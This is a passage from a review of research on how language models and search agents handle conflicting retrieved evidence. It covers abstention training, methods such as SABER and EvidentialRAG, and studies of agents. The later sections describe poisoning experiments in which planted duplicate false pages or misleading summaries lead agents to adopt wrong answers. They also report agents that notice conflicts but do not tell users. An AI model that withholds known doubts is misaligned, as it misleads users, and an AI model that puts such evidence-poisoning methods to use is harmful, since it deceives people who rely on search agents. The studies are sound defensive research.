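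In Cognitive Pairwise Training, Li and colleagues first teach a model to judge which of two solutions to a mathematics problem is more trustworthy. The model learns this by imitating about 70,000 comparisons from a much larger model. It then goes through ordinary mathematics training, including reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. The extra stage nearly eliminated the loss of abstention in the three Qwen3 models and reduced it from 14.9 to 4.9 points in Llama-3.2-3B.

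They then gave 4-billion-parameter models the 458 questions with search results from Cattan and colleagues, without further training. The table shows the share of replies they counted as correct, averaged over eight attempts per question. They required the model to abstain on conflicts without a consensus.

| Training | Sources agree | Outdated information | No consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.4% | 51.2% | 42.1% |
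| Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 76.7% | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards abstention | 75.5% | 57.5% | 39.0% |
| Cognitive Pairwise Training and reinforcement learning | 80.4% | 61.5% | 35.1% |

Pairwise training gave the best results on questions with a definite answer, but the base model did better on conflicts without a consensus. Li and colleagues attribute this to the base model abstaining too often, even on answerable questions. They emphasise another figure, 67.8% against 55.2% for the base model, which counts a question as solved if any of the eight attempts succeeds. Users normally see only one attempt, so the averages matter more.

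Abstaining is also a questionable target for these questions. The percentages in the last column fit a group of 230 questions, the number of disputed and complementary questions combined. If the column covers both types, abstaining would be counted as the correct reply to "Who has the biggest airport?", although the question has two correct answers.

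## Can a measure of the conflict decide when to answer?

Fine-tuning and rewards are meant to make the model itself express doubt. A system can instead estimate how reliable an answer is without relying on the model's wording, and use that estimate to choose whether to answer, report the conflict or abstain. In a simple case, Han and colleagues score answers to health questions by subtracting an estimated risk of error from confidence. More elaborate methods assess the model's stored answer and the document's answer separately, or measure how strongly the sources contradict each other.

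### Comparing two probabilities

*ClashEval* (2024), by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, contains an early rule of this kind, which needs no training. The model answers once without the document and once with it, and the system keeps the answer whose tokens have the higher probability. For example, if a model gives "Harry Morgan" a probability of 0.8 from memory and "McLean Stevenson" a probability of 0.6 after reading a false tool result, the system returns "Harry Morgan".

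Zhu and colleagues tested this rule on their five datasets. When only the stored answer was right, Llama-3.1-8B kept it in 35% to 61% of cases with the rule and in 2% to 18% when it just read the document. When only the document's answer was right, the rule selected it in 87% to 94% of cases. But on TriviaQA, the model was right 68.8% of the time with the rule and 80.8% without any document. One likely reason is that a model gives a high probability to a name it has just read, whether or not the name is correct. The rule also has to return one of the two answers even if both probabilities are low.

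### How SABER works

In *Trust or Abstain?*, Zhu and colleagues propose SABER (Self-Aware Belief Estimator for RAG), which estimates for each of the two answers whether it is right. It has five steps:

1. The model reads the question alone, and the system records the model's activations at one layer. They contain some information about whether the model knows the answer.
2. The model writes three chains of reasoning from stored knowledge, with the instruction to assume that this knowledge is correct. It writes three more from the document, with the instruction to assume that the document is reliable.
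3. The model rereads each chain with the question of whether it is factually reliable. The system records the activations over the reasoning instead of using the model's reply, and averages them over the three chains on each side.
4. Two small neural networks receive all these recordings. One estimates the probability that the stored answer is right, and the other estimates the same for the document's answer.
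5. The system compares both estimates with a cutoff, normally 0.5. If one estimate passes, it returns that answer. If both pass, it returns the answer with the higher estimate. If neither passes, it abstains, or gives the likelier answer anyway if the operator has switched abstention off.

The language model stays unchanged. Only the two networks need training, on about 55,000 questions for each model, with labels showing whether each answer was right.

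The reasoning improves results enough to justify the extra computation. Using activations from the reasoning alone scored 13.4 points higher than using those from the question alone, on a measure that averages how often the system follows a correct document and how often it keeps a correct stored answer. Using three reasoning chains per side instead of one added as much as 3.2 points.

SABER estimates the probability of each answer separately, which allows for both being wrong, but the estimates may be inconsistent. If only one of the two answers can be right, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, yet SABER could still give one 0.8 and the other 0.7. It would then return the first answer without mentioning the second, although two strong, incompatible candidates are a good reason to report a conflict.

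### Where SABER wins and loses

The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B with abstention switched off. The "best prompt" column uses whichever of four prompts did best on each dataset. These prompts ask the model to judge its own answer, the document or both. CR-DPO fine-tunes a model to compare the two answers in writing.

| Dataset | Memory only | Document, plain prompt | Best prompt | *ClashEval* rule | CR-DPO | SABER |
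|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | 31.2% | 57.0% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 47.9% | 58.4% |
| ConflictQA | 22.7% | 46.8% | 47.3% | 47.0% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| ConflictBank | 23.5% | 69.4% | 61.2% | 69.6% | 52.3% | 80.2% |
| TriviaQA | 80.8% | 57.1% | 78.8% | 68.8% | 84.2% | 85.2% |
| Natural Questions | 41.3% | 46.7% | 50.4% | 51.7% | 61.2% | 52.1% |

In 19 of the 20 combinations of four models and five datasets, SABER was more accurate than every method that leaves the model unchanged. The exception was ConFiQA with Qwen2.5-7B, where a prompt reached 59.5% and SABER 57.0%. SABER also beat CR-DPO in 17 of the 20, including all ten with the 3-billion-parameter models.

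CR-DPO's clearest win was on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B, where it led by 9.1 points. Part of the difference may arise because SABER can only choose between two finished answers, while CR-DPO writes a new one and can be right when both earlier answers are wrong. On TriviaQA, SABER was slightly more accurate overall but relied heavily on memory. It kept 98.6% of the right stored answers, but when only the document was right, it followed the document just 66.7% of the time, against 95.8% for CR-DPO. Those last two percentages are based on about 24 cases (16 for SABER and 23 for CR-DPO), because the TriviaQA and Natural Questions test sets have only about 240 questions each.

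### Trading coverage for fewer errors

With abstention switched on, the cutoff determines how cautious the system is. The next table shows this for Llama-3.1-8B on all the test questions. The last three columns apply the earlier scoring rule, in which a wrong answer loses $L$ points. The scores for $L=3$ and $L=9$ follow from the coverage and error rates that Zhu and colleagues report.

| Cutoff | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Points per 100 questions, $L=1$ | $L=3$ | $L=9$ |
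|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84.0% | 27.1% | 38 | −7 | −144 |
| 0.50 | 65.1% | 16.3% | 44 | 23 | −41 |
| 0.75 | 55.2% | 12.0% | 42 | 29 | −11 |
| 0.90 | 46.9% | 9.1% | 38 | 30 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 41.2% | 7.8% | 35 | 28 | 9 |

If SABER's estimates were perfectly calibrated, the best cutoffs would be 0.5 for $L=1$, 0.75 for $L=3$ and 0.9 for $L=9$. The best cutoffs are actually close to 0.5, 0.85 and at least 0.95, respectively, so the higher estimates are slightly too confident. When the penalty for a mistake is nine times the reward for a right answer, even the strictest setting is barely better than always abstaining.

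Prompts did much worse. The best one told Llama-3.1-8B that the document might be untrustworthy and allowed it to reply "I don't know". The model then answered 59.8% of the questions and got 28.8% of those wrong. When SABER answered almost the same share of the questions, about 14% of its answers were wrong. But this comparison favours SABER, because its networks had learned from tens of thousands of questions from the same datasets, while the prompted model had no such training.

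Zhu and colleagues therefore also tested SABER on each dataset after training it only on the others. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points on TriviaQA and 3.3 on Natural Questions, but by 7.1 on ConflictQA and 25.4 on ConflictBank. This left its ConflictBank accuracy at 54.3%, compared with 69.4% for the same model with the plain prompt and the document. In all four models, SABER was less accurate than the plain prompt on ConflictBank when it hadn't trained on that dataset.

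The paper presents these results more favourably because, for each test, it compares SABER with the prompt that best balances memory and context, which is often inaccurate overall. On ConflictBank with Qwen2.5-3B, SABER's accuracy of 64.3% was 24.7 points above that prompt's 39.6%, but below the plain prompt's 65.9%. The drops on ConFiQA were small, but only one of its three parts was left out of training at a time, so training still included two closely related sets. These tests also measured accuracy without abstention, so it is unknown whether a cutoff chosen on familiar data would keep errors equally low on new data.

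### Why the conflict can disappear in the result

Dempster-Shafer theory, developed in the 1960s and 1970s, is a way to combine evidence from several sources. It differs from ordinary probability in that a source can leave part of its belief uncommitted. Suppose source 1 puts 0.9 on A and 0.1 on "unknown", which means that it could be any of the possible answers. Source 2 puts 0.9 on B and 0.1 on "unknown". The theory multiplies each part of one source's belief by each part of the other's:

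| | Source 2: B (0.9) | Source 2: unknown (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1: A (0.9) | 0.81 contradiction | 0.09 for A |
| Source 1: unknown (0.1) | 0.09 for B | 0.01 unknown |

A and B can't both be true, so the classical rule discards the 0.81 and divides the rest by 0.19 to make it add up to 1. A and B then get 0.47 each, and "unknown" gets only 0.05. A single source that finds A and B equally likely could give the same three numbers, so a reader who sees only the numbers can't tell that the two sources contradict each other almost completely.

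The rule can also produce false certainty. If both sources put their remaining 0.1 on a third answer, C, instead of "unknown", then every combination except C with C is a contradiction. Normalisation then gives C a probability of 1, although each source considered it unlikely. A system meant to react to conflict must therefore keep the conflict (0.81 in the earlier example) as a separate quantity or move it somewhere it remains visible.

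### Three kinds of reply

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, move part of the conflict into "unknown". Their system, EvidentialRAG, retrieves five passages, and a small model (Llama-3-8B) scores how strongly each one supports each possible answer. If a passage gives the answers evidence scores $e_1,\dots,e_M$, then

$$\text{belief in answer } j=\frac{e_j}{S},\qquad \text{unknown}=\frac{M}{S},\qquad S=M+\sum_{j=1}^{M} e_j$$

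With two possible answers, a passage that scores 18 for A and 0 for B gives a belief of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for "unknown", as in the example. An irrelevant passage scores 0 for both, so all of the belief goes to "unknown".

To combine two passages, let $K$ be the contradiction (0.81 in the example) and $h$ the part that both leave open (0.01). The new value for "unknown" is

$$U=h+\lambda K$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the conflict to keep. The answers divide the rest in proportion to their uncontradicted support. The system adds the passages one by one and then chooses a reply. If $U$ is below 0.35, a larger model (Llama-3-70B) answers directly. From 0.35 up to 0.65 it explains that the sources disagree, and from 0.65 it abstains. In the example, the choice of rule determines the reply:

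| Rule | A | B | Unknown | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, normalised | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 | Direct answer |
| $\lambda=0$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | Direct answer |
| $\lambda=0.6$ (default) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Conflict report |
| $\lambda=1$ | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 | Abstention |

Hossain and colleagues tested the system on the ambiguous part of CRAG, a set of factual questions whose retrieved evidence may be unreliable or contradictory. With the default rule, 34.8% of replies contained a false or unsupported claim, and the system properly reported 51.2% of the real conflicts. With the classical rule, these figures were 45.6% and 31.2%. This is good evidence that keeping the conflict matters. The difference between $\lambda=0.6$ and $\lambda=1$ was too small to be meaningful. Corrective RAG, an existing system that checks the quality of retrieved pages and tries to repair bad results,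 made false or unsupported claims in 45.3% of replies and properly reported 35.2% of the conflicts.

EvidentialRAG also abstained more often than Corrective RAG on these questions (39.2% against 25.1%). It seems to abstain selectively, because on MuSiQue, whose questions have no planted conflicts, it abstained less often than Corrective RAG (5.2% against 12.5%) and was almost as accurate.

A weakness of the design is that a single number, $U$, represents both missing and conflicting evidence. Suppose one passage gives A 0.5 and leaves 0.5 open, and the other is irrelevant. $K$ is 0 because nothing contradicts A, but $U$ is 0.5, so the system prompts the larger model to explain a disagreement that doesn't exist. Hossain and colleagues calculate the average conflict between passages but use it only for diagnosis. Routing on this average as well as on $U$ would avoid the mistake.

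The result also depends on the order in which the search ranked the passages. With three passages of strength 0.9, two for A and one for B, the formulas give $U=0.54$ if the passage for B comes last, and the system reports a conflict. If that passage comes first or second, they give $U=0.19$ and the system answers A. The formulas also treat passages as independent, so a copy of a page counts as further confirmation and raises A from 0.9 to 0.99.

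Some of the reported results are puzzling. With cutoffs of 0.20 and 0.50, the system abstained on 48.5% of the CRAG questions and made false or unsupported claims in 38.2% of replies. With the more permissive cutoffs of 0.50 and 0.80, it abstained on 28.4%, but only 32.1% of replies contained such claims. If $U$ identified the risky questions, abstaining more often should have reduced the share of replies with such claims. The system also did well on ConflictQA, where the document contradicts the model's memory, even though $U$ only compares passages with each other, not with what the model remembers. The paper also reports 12 to 19 GB of memory use, but a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 35 GB even at four bits per parameter. Unless the figure covers only one of several processors, the efficiency results need checking.

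### Conflict as a training weight

*ERA* (Evidence-based Reliability Alignment; Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses the conflict measure during training instead. It sorts questions into four groups, according to whether the model knows the answer and whether the retrieved documents contain it. The model is trained to give the correct answer in three groups and to say "I don't know" in the fourth, where neither the model nor the documents have the answer. In that group, training treats even the correct answer as worse than "I don't know", to discourage lucky guesses.

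ERA adds two small components to the model. One reads the activations for the question alone, and the other reads those for the question with its documents. Each divides its belief between "supported", "unsupported" and "unknown". If $s_1$ and $n_1$ are the first component's beliefs in "supported" and "unsupported", and $s_2$ and $n_2$ are the second's, the conflict is

$$\kappa=s_1n_2+n_1s_2$$

This is the discarded product from the Dempster-Shafer example. Training then multiplies the preference (DPO) part of each example's loss by

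$$w=1+\kappa(1-u_2)$$

where $u_2$ is the second component's belief in "unknown". Suppose the first component puts 0.8 on "unsupported" and 0.1 on each of the others, while the second puts 0.8 on "supported" and 0.1 on each of the others. Then $\kappa=0.65$ and the example counts almost 1.6 times as much as usual. If the second component is mostly undecided, with 0.2 on "supported", 0.1 on "unsupported" and 0.7 on "unknown", the weight is only 1.05.

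The measure is less about conflicting answers than its name suggests. "Supported" means that the documents contain the correct answer, so a question counts as "unsupported" if its documents don't help, even when the model can answer it from memory. Both components learn to predict the same label, so if both predicted it perfectly, they would never disagree and $\kappa$ would be close to zero. A high $\kappa$ therefore shows that the question alone gave a misleading impression of how useful the documents would be. It doesn't show that the model remembers one answer while a document gives another.

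Shin and colleagues compared ERA with Divide-Then-Align, an earlier method that trains on the same four groups without a conflict measure. Their overall score combines the F1 scores for answers and abstentions. ERA scored 0.545 against 0.465 for Divide-Then-Align in Qwen3-8B, and 0.604 against 0.524 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen, almost all of the gain came from better answers, since the F1 score for abstentions barely changed (0.520 against 0.517). In Llama, both F1 scores improved. The documents in the main tests came from an ordinary Wikipedia search, and the unhelpful ones lacked the answer, so the results mostly concern missing evidence. After training, ERA either answers or abstains, without showing the user the value of $\kappa$.

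### Tests with planted contradictions

Two other methods use tests in which a document contradicts either the proposed answer or the model's memory. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) checks a finished answer against the retrieved passages. A small classifier estimates whether each passage supports the answer, refutes it or does neither. A second classifier uses summary figures, such as the strongest support, the strongest refutation and the disagreement between passages, to label the answer as supported, refuted or insufficiently supported. The system gives the answer only if it is labelled as supported and scores above a cutoff.

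Qiu and colleagues created the refuted cases by changing a correct answer, for instance by swapping a name or a date, and keeping the passages that supported the original. These cases contain real contradictions between an answer and its evidence, but not between two sources. On this test, SURE-RAG reached an average F1 score of 0.91 over the three labels, against 0.73 for GPT-4o as a judge and 0.65 for a method that averaged the passage scores. Unresolved conflict between passages and missing evidence both fall under "insufficient", so a user couldn't tell from the label alone which had occurred.

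Qiu and colleagues also show that such a test can easily mislead. In a pilot on scientific claims, a classifier given only the length of the texts scored 21% higher than SURE-RAG, and one given only the number of words they shared scored 41% higher. The altered examples evidently differed from the originals in ways unrelated to their meaning. Qiu and colleagues then designed their main test to make such shortcuts less useful. SABER's collapse on ConflictBank may have a similar cause, because a network trained on artificially altered documents can learn the style of the alterations.

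*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Transparent Conflict Resolution (TCR). It uses two trained encoders, each of which turns a text into a list of numbers. One is meant to place texts on the same subject close together, and the other is meant to separate statements that contradict each other. TCR calculates a score from each encoder, adds an estimate of whether the model can answer from memory, and passes all three to the model through a few trained tokens in front of the prompt.

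On 5,000 facts with generated paraphrases and contradictions, TCR detected conflicts with an F1 score of 84.3%, compared with 71.2% for prompting. This was a favourable test, because TCR was trained on the same kind of facts. Ye and colleagues also ran a more relevant test, using trivia questions paired with correct, irrelevant or contradictory documents. Misleading documents overrode the model 29.3 percentage points less often with TCR than with prompting. The consistency score compares the document with the question, and a question usually makes no claim that a document could contradict, so it is unclear why the score works. TCR's three scores help the model choose an answer, but they don't trigger it to report a conflict or abstain.

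### What the methods need

| Method | Access to the model | Labelled data | Extra work per question | Possible replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ClashEval* rule | Token probabilities | None | A second answer | One of two answers |
| SABER | Activations | About 55,000 questions per model | Six chains of reasoning and six checks | Answer or abstention |
| EvidentialRAG | Text only | Questions for setting $\lambda$ and the cutoffs | A smaller model scores every passage | Answer, conflict report or abstention |
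| ERA | Weights | 5,000 questions | None after training | Answer or abstention |
| SURE-RAG | Text only | About 20,000 answer-passage pairs in the dataset | A small classifier reads every passage | Answer or abstention |
| TCR | Weights | Generated true and false statements | Two encoders and an estimate from the model | Answer |

A company that uses a commercial model through an online service usually can't read the model's activations or change its weights, which rules out SABER, ERA and TCR. EvidentialRAG and SURE-RAG can work with any model because they need only its text. EvidentialRAG is also the only method in the table that can produce a conflict report.

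A method that trains quickly can still need a lot of computation to answer each question. Zhu and colleagues needed about 15 hours of GPU time to record activations from four models and less than one more hour to train SABER's networks, compared with 72 hours for CR-DPO. But SABER then has to write and check six chains of reasoning, each up to 256 tokens long, for every question. Hossain and colleagues report that EvidentialRAG takes an average of 2.1 seconds per question, compared with 1.2 for ordinary RAG.

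The largest piece of work that is easy to overlook is checking whether a method still works on new data. SURE-RAG clearly beat GPT-4o on its own test, but on HaluBench, a collection of answers with and without unsupported claims, its F1 score for detecting unsafe answers was 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o. Cutoffs can also fail on new data, so an operator has to check them on questions from the system's actual users. Measuring an error rate of about 10% to within 3 percentage points takes roughly 400 answered questions. If only one question in twenty involves a conflict, finding 400 conflict cases takes about 8,000 questions, and someone has to establish the right answer or the right conflict report for each of those 400.

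## Does uncertainty survive a long search by an agent?

The methods in the last section start from a question and a given set of documents, but an agent collects its documents as it goes. It writes a search query, reads the results, decides whether to search again and eventually answers. A run can take dozens of steps, but the user usually reads only the final message. If the agent finds a conflict in its third step, the user won't learn of it unless that message mentions it.

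An agent that chooses its own evidence can also miss a conflict. According to *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026), what an agent finds early influences what it searches for next, which pages it opens and when it stops. Its report may summarise those pages faithfully and still be one-sided, and nobody can tell this from the report alone.

### Doubt lost between steps

*ECHOSPEC* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) compares how four search agents handled a question about where the composer of the song "A House Is Not A Motel" died. All four identified him as Arthur Lee of the rock band Love. Two of them then searched for Arthur Lee's place of death, found a page about a British politician of the same name and answered "Avening, Gloucestershire" instead of Memphis, Tennessee. These two agents had carried over only the name from the first step, with nothing to identify which Arthur Lee it referred to.

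Such losses make the final answer look more reliable than it is. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of identifying the right person and, if it does, a 90% chance of finding the right place. Ignoring cases where it identifies the wrong person but still gives the right place, its answer is right 63% of the time. But an agent that considers only its last step will report 90% confidence.

*LProp* (2026) describes a general pattern in which an agent passes on a result without its uncertainty, later steps treat the tentative judgement as reliable, and the agent misses chances to check it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a confidence score at the final step comes too late to help. Passing a single number from step to step would not be enough either. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a score can warn of a risky answer without preserving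 what the agent needs to choose a remedy. In the example, "70%" would have been less useful than "several people have this name". Fuller notes preserve more of this information, but the model then has more text to read at every later step, which takes more compute.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found in its experiments that access to web search made agents more overconfident, while access to a code interpreter made them less so. A plausible reason is that faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search almost always returns something that looks like an answer.

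### Noticing a conflict and telling the user

In *Accurate but Not Humble*, published in October 2026, Sun and colleagues measured separately whether agents notice a conflict, follow it up and tell the user. They tested five configurations, each a language model combined with software that gives it tools and manages its steps. These were Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B in ToolOrchestra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5 in OpenHands, and Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B in Qwen-Agent. (One of their tables lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.)

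In one part of the test, Sun and colleagues paired each question with two contradictory passages, or with two that agreed in a control version. In the other part, conflicts could arise naturally during a search. The questions came from GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp, three sets that require many steps. For each model, they picked questions that it answered wrongly from memory and kept answering the same way when asked again, so a successful search should contradict the model's belief. The controls were questions that the model got right or had no firm belief about.

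GPT-5 read each run as a judge, and three measures summarise its verdicts.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Identify | F1 score for recognising a specific conflict or gap before the final message, where conflict questions should produce a recognition and controls should not |
| Solve | Runs in which the agent recognised a problem, then made another tool call, never repeated an identical call and finished in time, divided by all runs in which it recognised a problem |
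| Escalate | Wrong answers whose final message names a disagreement or a specific alternative, divided by all wrong answers, on conflict questions only |

Solve measures effort, because the follow-up counts even if it fails. The design's main strength is that it separates Identify from Escalate. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, let an agent pass their check for missed conflicts if it mentions the conflict in either its reasoning or its answer. An agent that notices a conflict but doesn't tell the user can therefore still pass.

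This gap was clearest on BrowseComp, where Claude Code scored 90.0% on Identify but zero on Escalate. It answered 55.2% of the 116 conflict questions correctly, and none of its roughly 52 wrong answers came with a specific warning.

Across all datasets, more accurate configurations escalated less. In a curve fitted to the results, the escalation rate falls from about 38% at low accuracy to under 10% at high accuracy. For Solve, the rate falls from about 45% to under 10%, while for Identify it shows no clear relationship with accuracy. The researchers suggest that models get no credit for raising a doubt, either in training or on leaderboards. The section on rewards discusses this incentive.

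The trend is weaker than the curve suggests. The next table gives accuracy and Escalate for three configurations.

| Configuration | BrowseComp: accuracy / Escalate | MoNaCo: accuracy / Escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 8.3% / 41.0% | 30.2% / 38.8% |
| GPT-5 in OpenHands | 29.4% / about 3% | 30.1% / 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 55.2% / 0% | 8.3% / 13.9% |

The pattern holds on BrowseComp, but on MoNaCo, Nemotron escalated about 24 times as often as GPT-5 despite equal accuracy. The low end of the curve also includes the supplied conflicts, where accuracy was 3.0% to 6.5% and the Escalate rate averaged 39% over four configurations. Those agents were given the contradiction at the start, so part of the trend may come from mixing two kinds of test.

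Sun and colleagues recorded where the correct answer appeared in runs that ended wrongly, and where the model's mistaken belief appeared in runs that ended correctly. Both appeared most often in the first tenth of a run. In the runs that ended wrongly, the agent had therefore often written or read the correct answer near the beginning and then dropped it. But they only counted mentions of a name, and an agent may list the correct answer as one of several guesses without noticing any conflict. The result therefore doesn't show that agents recognise conflicts early and then forget them.

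### One added clause

Sun and colleagues then added a clause to the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before its task. They asked the model to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion, name what disagreed with what, and state any remaining doubt in the final answer. The model still had to give an answer. The table shows the results on MoNaCo before and after this change.

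| Model | Escalate | Accuracy, conflict questions | Accuracy, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% → 60.7% | 30.1% → 23.2% | 50.2% → 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% → 60.8% | 8.3% → 3.7% | 14.0% → 7.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% → 44.9% | 26.9% → 25.9% | 42.4% → 29.5% |
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 38.8% → 38.8% | 30.2% → 11.1% | 29.0% → 10.5% |

GPT-5 can evidently describe a conflict when asked, so inability does not explain why it didn't do so earlier. The effect varied by dataset. On BrowseComp, GPT-5's Escalate score rose by 28 points, but Claude Code's rose only from 0 to 3.9%. Nemotron's unchanged score may be a copying error, because its accuracy fell by almost two-thirds and its score on GAIA is also identical before and after (22.8%).

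Whether the clause helped GPT-5 overall depends on how much harm an unflagged error does. On GPT-5's 261 conflict questions in MoNaCo, the clause cut right answers from about 79 to 61 and wrong answers without a warning from about 179 to 79, ignoring the partial credit that the dataset gives for numbers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer without a warning loses $L$ points and a wrong answer with a warning scores 0, the clause raises the total score when $100L>18$, or $L>0.18$. It therefore helps even if an unflagged error does only a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

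This calculation assumes that GPT-5 did not also start attaching warnings to its right answers, but the study doesn't report whether it did. Escalate covers only wrong answers to conflict questions. A model that added "but another source gives a different figure" to 60% of all its replies could get the same score, and its warnings would not help the user distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on the controls also fell by 13 points, more than on the conflict questions, so the clause also affected questions where there was no reason for doubt. The researchers have released the runs, so someone could check the assumption by calculating the same rate for right answers and for controls.

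### How far the scores can be trusted

Identify has weaknesses of its own. A question counts as a conflict if the model held a false belief before searching, so an agent whose search found no page contradicting that belief still counts as having missed a conflict. The judge also accepts naming a missing fact as recognition, so the score mixes conflict with missing evidence. The score also depends on the ratio of conflict questions to controls. Claude Code scored 22.0% on GAIA, where it had 11 conflict questions and 116 controls, but an agent that announced a conflict in every run would score about 16%.

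GPT-5 scored 0% on Identify in both GAIA and the supplied conflicts. The judge reads a model's written reasoning where it is available, but OpenAI doesn't release its models' full reasoning, so GPT-5 may have recognised conflicts in reasoning the judge couldn't see. This doesn't affect its low Escalate scores, which depend only on the final message. Two other models were stricter judges than GPT-5 on both measures, so the low rates aren't the result of using an unusually strict judge.

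Some percentages are based on very few cases. Claude Code's Escalate score of 50% on GAIA comes from only two wrong answers. Claude Code has no results for supplied conflicts because Sonnet 4.6 gave no usable answer from memory to any of 500 candidate questions.

The natural conflicts and their controls also use different questions, so comparisons between them are unreliable. Qwen3.5-9B scored 14.0% on BrowseComp's conflict questions and only 3.0% on the controls. The controls were probably harder, since the model had no firm belief about any of them. A false belief is unlikely to have raised its score on the conflict questions.

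Only Qwen-Agent ran with more than one model, and no model ran in more than one agent. If Claude Code doesn't mention a conflict, the cause could therefore be Sonnet 4.6, the software around it or the answer format the task requires. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this. They recommend, but did not test, that agent software offer an explicit action for abstaining or raising a doubt, so that a later tool call can't overwrite the abstention or doubt.

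### Copies that end the search

An agent can't report a conflict if it stops searching before it finds the other side. Yang and colleagues studied how this happens when many pages repeat one false claim. One of their test questions was when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. Wikipedia's article on Flannery names William Randolph Hearst, and its article on Hearst gives the year as 1887. The researchers added eight differently worded pages that gave 1890. Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to search Wikipedia, found three of these pages with its first query and answered "1890" without looking up Hearst.

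They repeated this with 1,114 questions that each require several facts. Agents could search a collection of 21 million passages up to four times, with three passages shown per search. The primary passage, which states the correct answer, always stayed in the collection. With one false page added, agents gave wrong answers to 29% to 48% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. With eight false pages, the share was 58% to 66% across Search-R1 and three Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, so a larger model did not help.

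Yang and colleagues also added eight copies of the correct answer, otherwise worded the same as the false copies, to check whether the agents' response depended on the claim being true. The correct copies raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, while the false copies lowered it to 5–9%. Both kinds of copies made Search-R1 stop sooner, after about 1.9 searches instead of 2.5. An earlier section showed how counting copies as independent sources distorts a probability, and here the copies also affect which evidence the agent sees.

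The next table covers questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly without any false pages. It shows how often the model still found the primary passage and how often it adopted the false answer.

| False pages | Found the primary passage | Adopted the false answer after finding it | Adopted it without finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% | 39.2% | 52.2% |
| 8 | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents weigh evidence well once they have it, and that the failure lies in finding it. The first column supports much of this. If the model had found the passage as often with eight pages as with one, it would have adopted the false answer in about 49% of cases instead of 62%. But 49% is still very high, and an agent that gives up three in ten right answers even when it has the primary passage doesn't weigh evidence all that well. The samples are also small. Qwen2.5-7B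 initially got only about 200 questions right, so the 30.8% is based on roughly 40.

### Evidence that the agent reads but doesn't use

Agents do much worse when they have to work out the truth from several documents. In *DRNOISE* (2026), Nie and colleagues wrote 100 tasks, such as finding the supplier that held a safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records lead to the right supplier, but no single record names it as the answer. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking summary that named the wrong supplier.

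| Model | Accuracy without the summary | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

A single copy of one document caused this damage. The agents often retrieved the true records but still followed the summary, and prompting them to verify their answers reduced the problem without eliminating it. The results probably differ from those on the Wikipedia questions because the evidence takes a different form. A passage that gives the answer as "1887" directly contradicts one that gives "1890", whereas a delivery log contradicts the summary only after the agent has combined it with other records.

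*DRNOISE* also includes a simple model of why a larger search budget may not help. Suppose an agent needs $m$ more steps to refute a false claim and, before each of them, stops with probability $s$. It then gives the false answer with probability

$$1-(1-s)^m$$

With $s=0.3$ and $m=3$, this is 66%, no matter how many searches the agent had left. Search-R1's behaviour fits this. When Yang and colleagues raised its limit from four searches to eight, with eight false pages present, the average number of searches it made rose only from 1.94 to 2.02.

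Obvious warning signs don't reliably make agents more careful either. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search engine with a program that writes results to the researchers' specifications, including results that appear to come from known fake-news sites. Several of the open models among the 12 systems tested still answered confidently. The systems also answered many HotpotQA questions correctly when every document was false, apparently from stored knowledge. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that an agent judged its sources well.

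### Training an agent to search past the copies

Ordinary training makes agents abstain less often. Yang and colleagues removed the evidence for some questions from the collection and trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Search-R1 method, which rewards only correct answers. Within 100 training steps, abstention on these questions fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% across three training runs. Some of the lost abstention was indiscriminate, though, since all the models in this comparison abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present.

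The EchoSpec method trains the agent on altered versions of the search collection. Some versions add copies of the primary passage or of a true or false claim. In others, the primary passage gives a different answer, and the agent should adopt it. In the rest, the primary passage is missing, and the agent should abstain. True and false claims share the same wording, so the agent can't learn to recognise the false ones by their style.

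In the first of two training stages, a 32-billion-parameter model receives a hint that names the articles leading to the answer, and searches until it has confirmed the answer in the primary passage. The researchers keep only runs in which each article's title had appeared in the question or an earlier result before the model searched for that article. They remove the hint and fine-tune the smaller model on about 3,600 of these runs.

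The second stage is reinforcement learning with these rewards:

- 1 point for a right answer if the agent has retrieved the primary passage, or for abstaining when the evidence is missing
- 0.25 points for a right answer without the primary passage
- 0 for abstaining when the evidence is available
- −0.1 for a wrong answer

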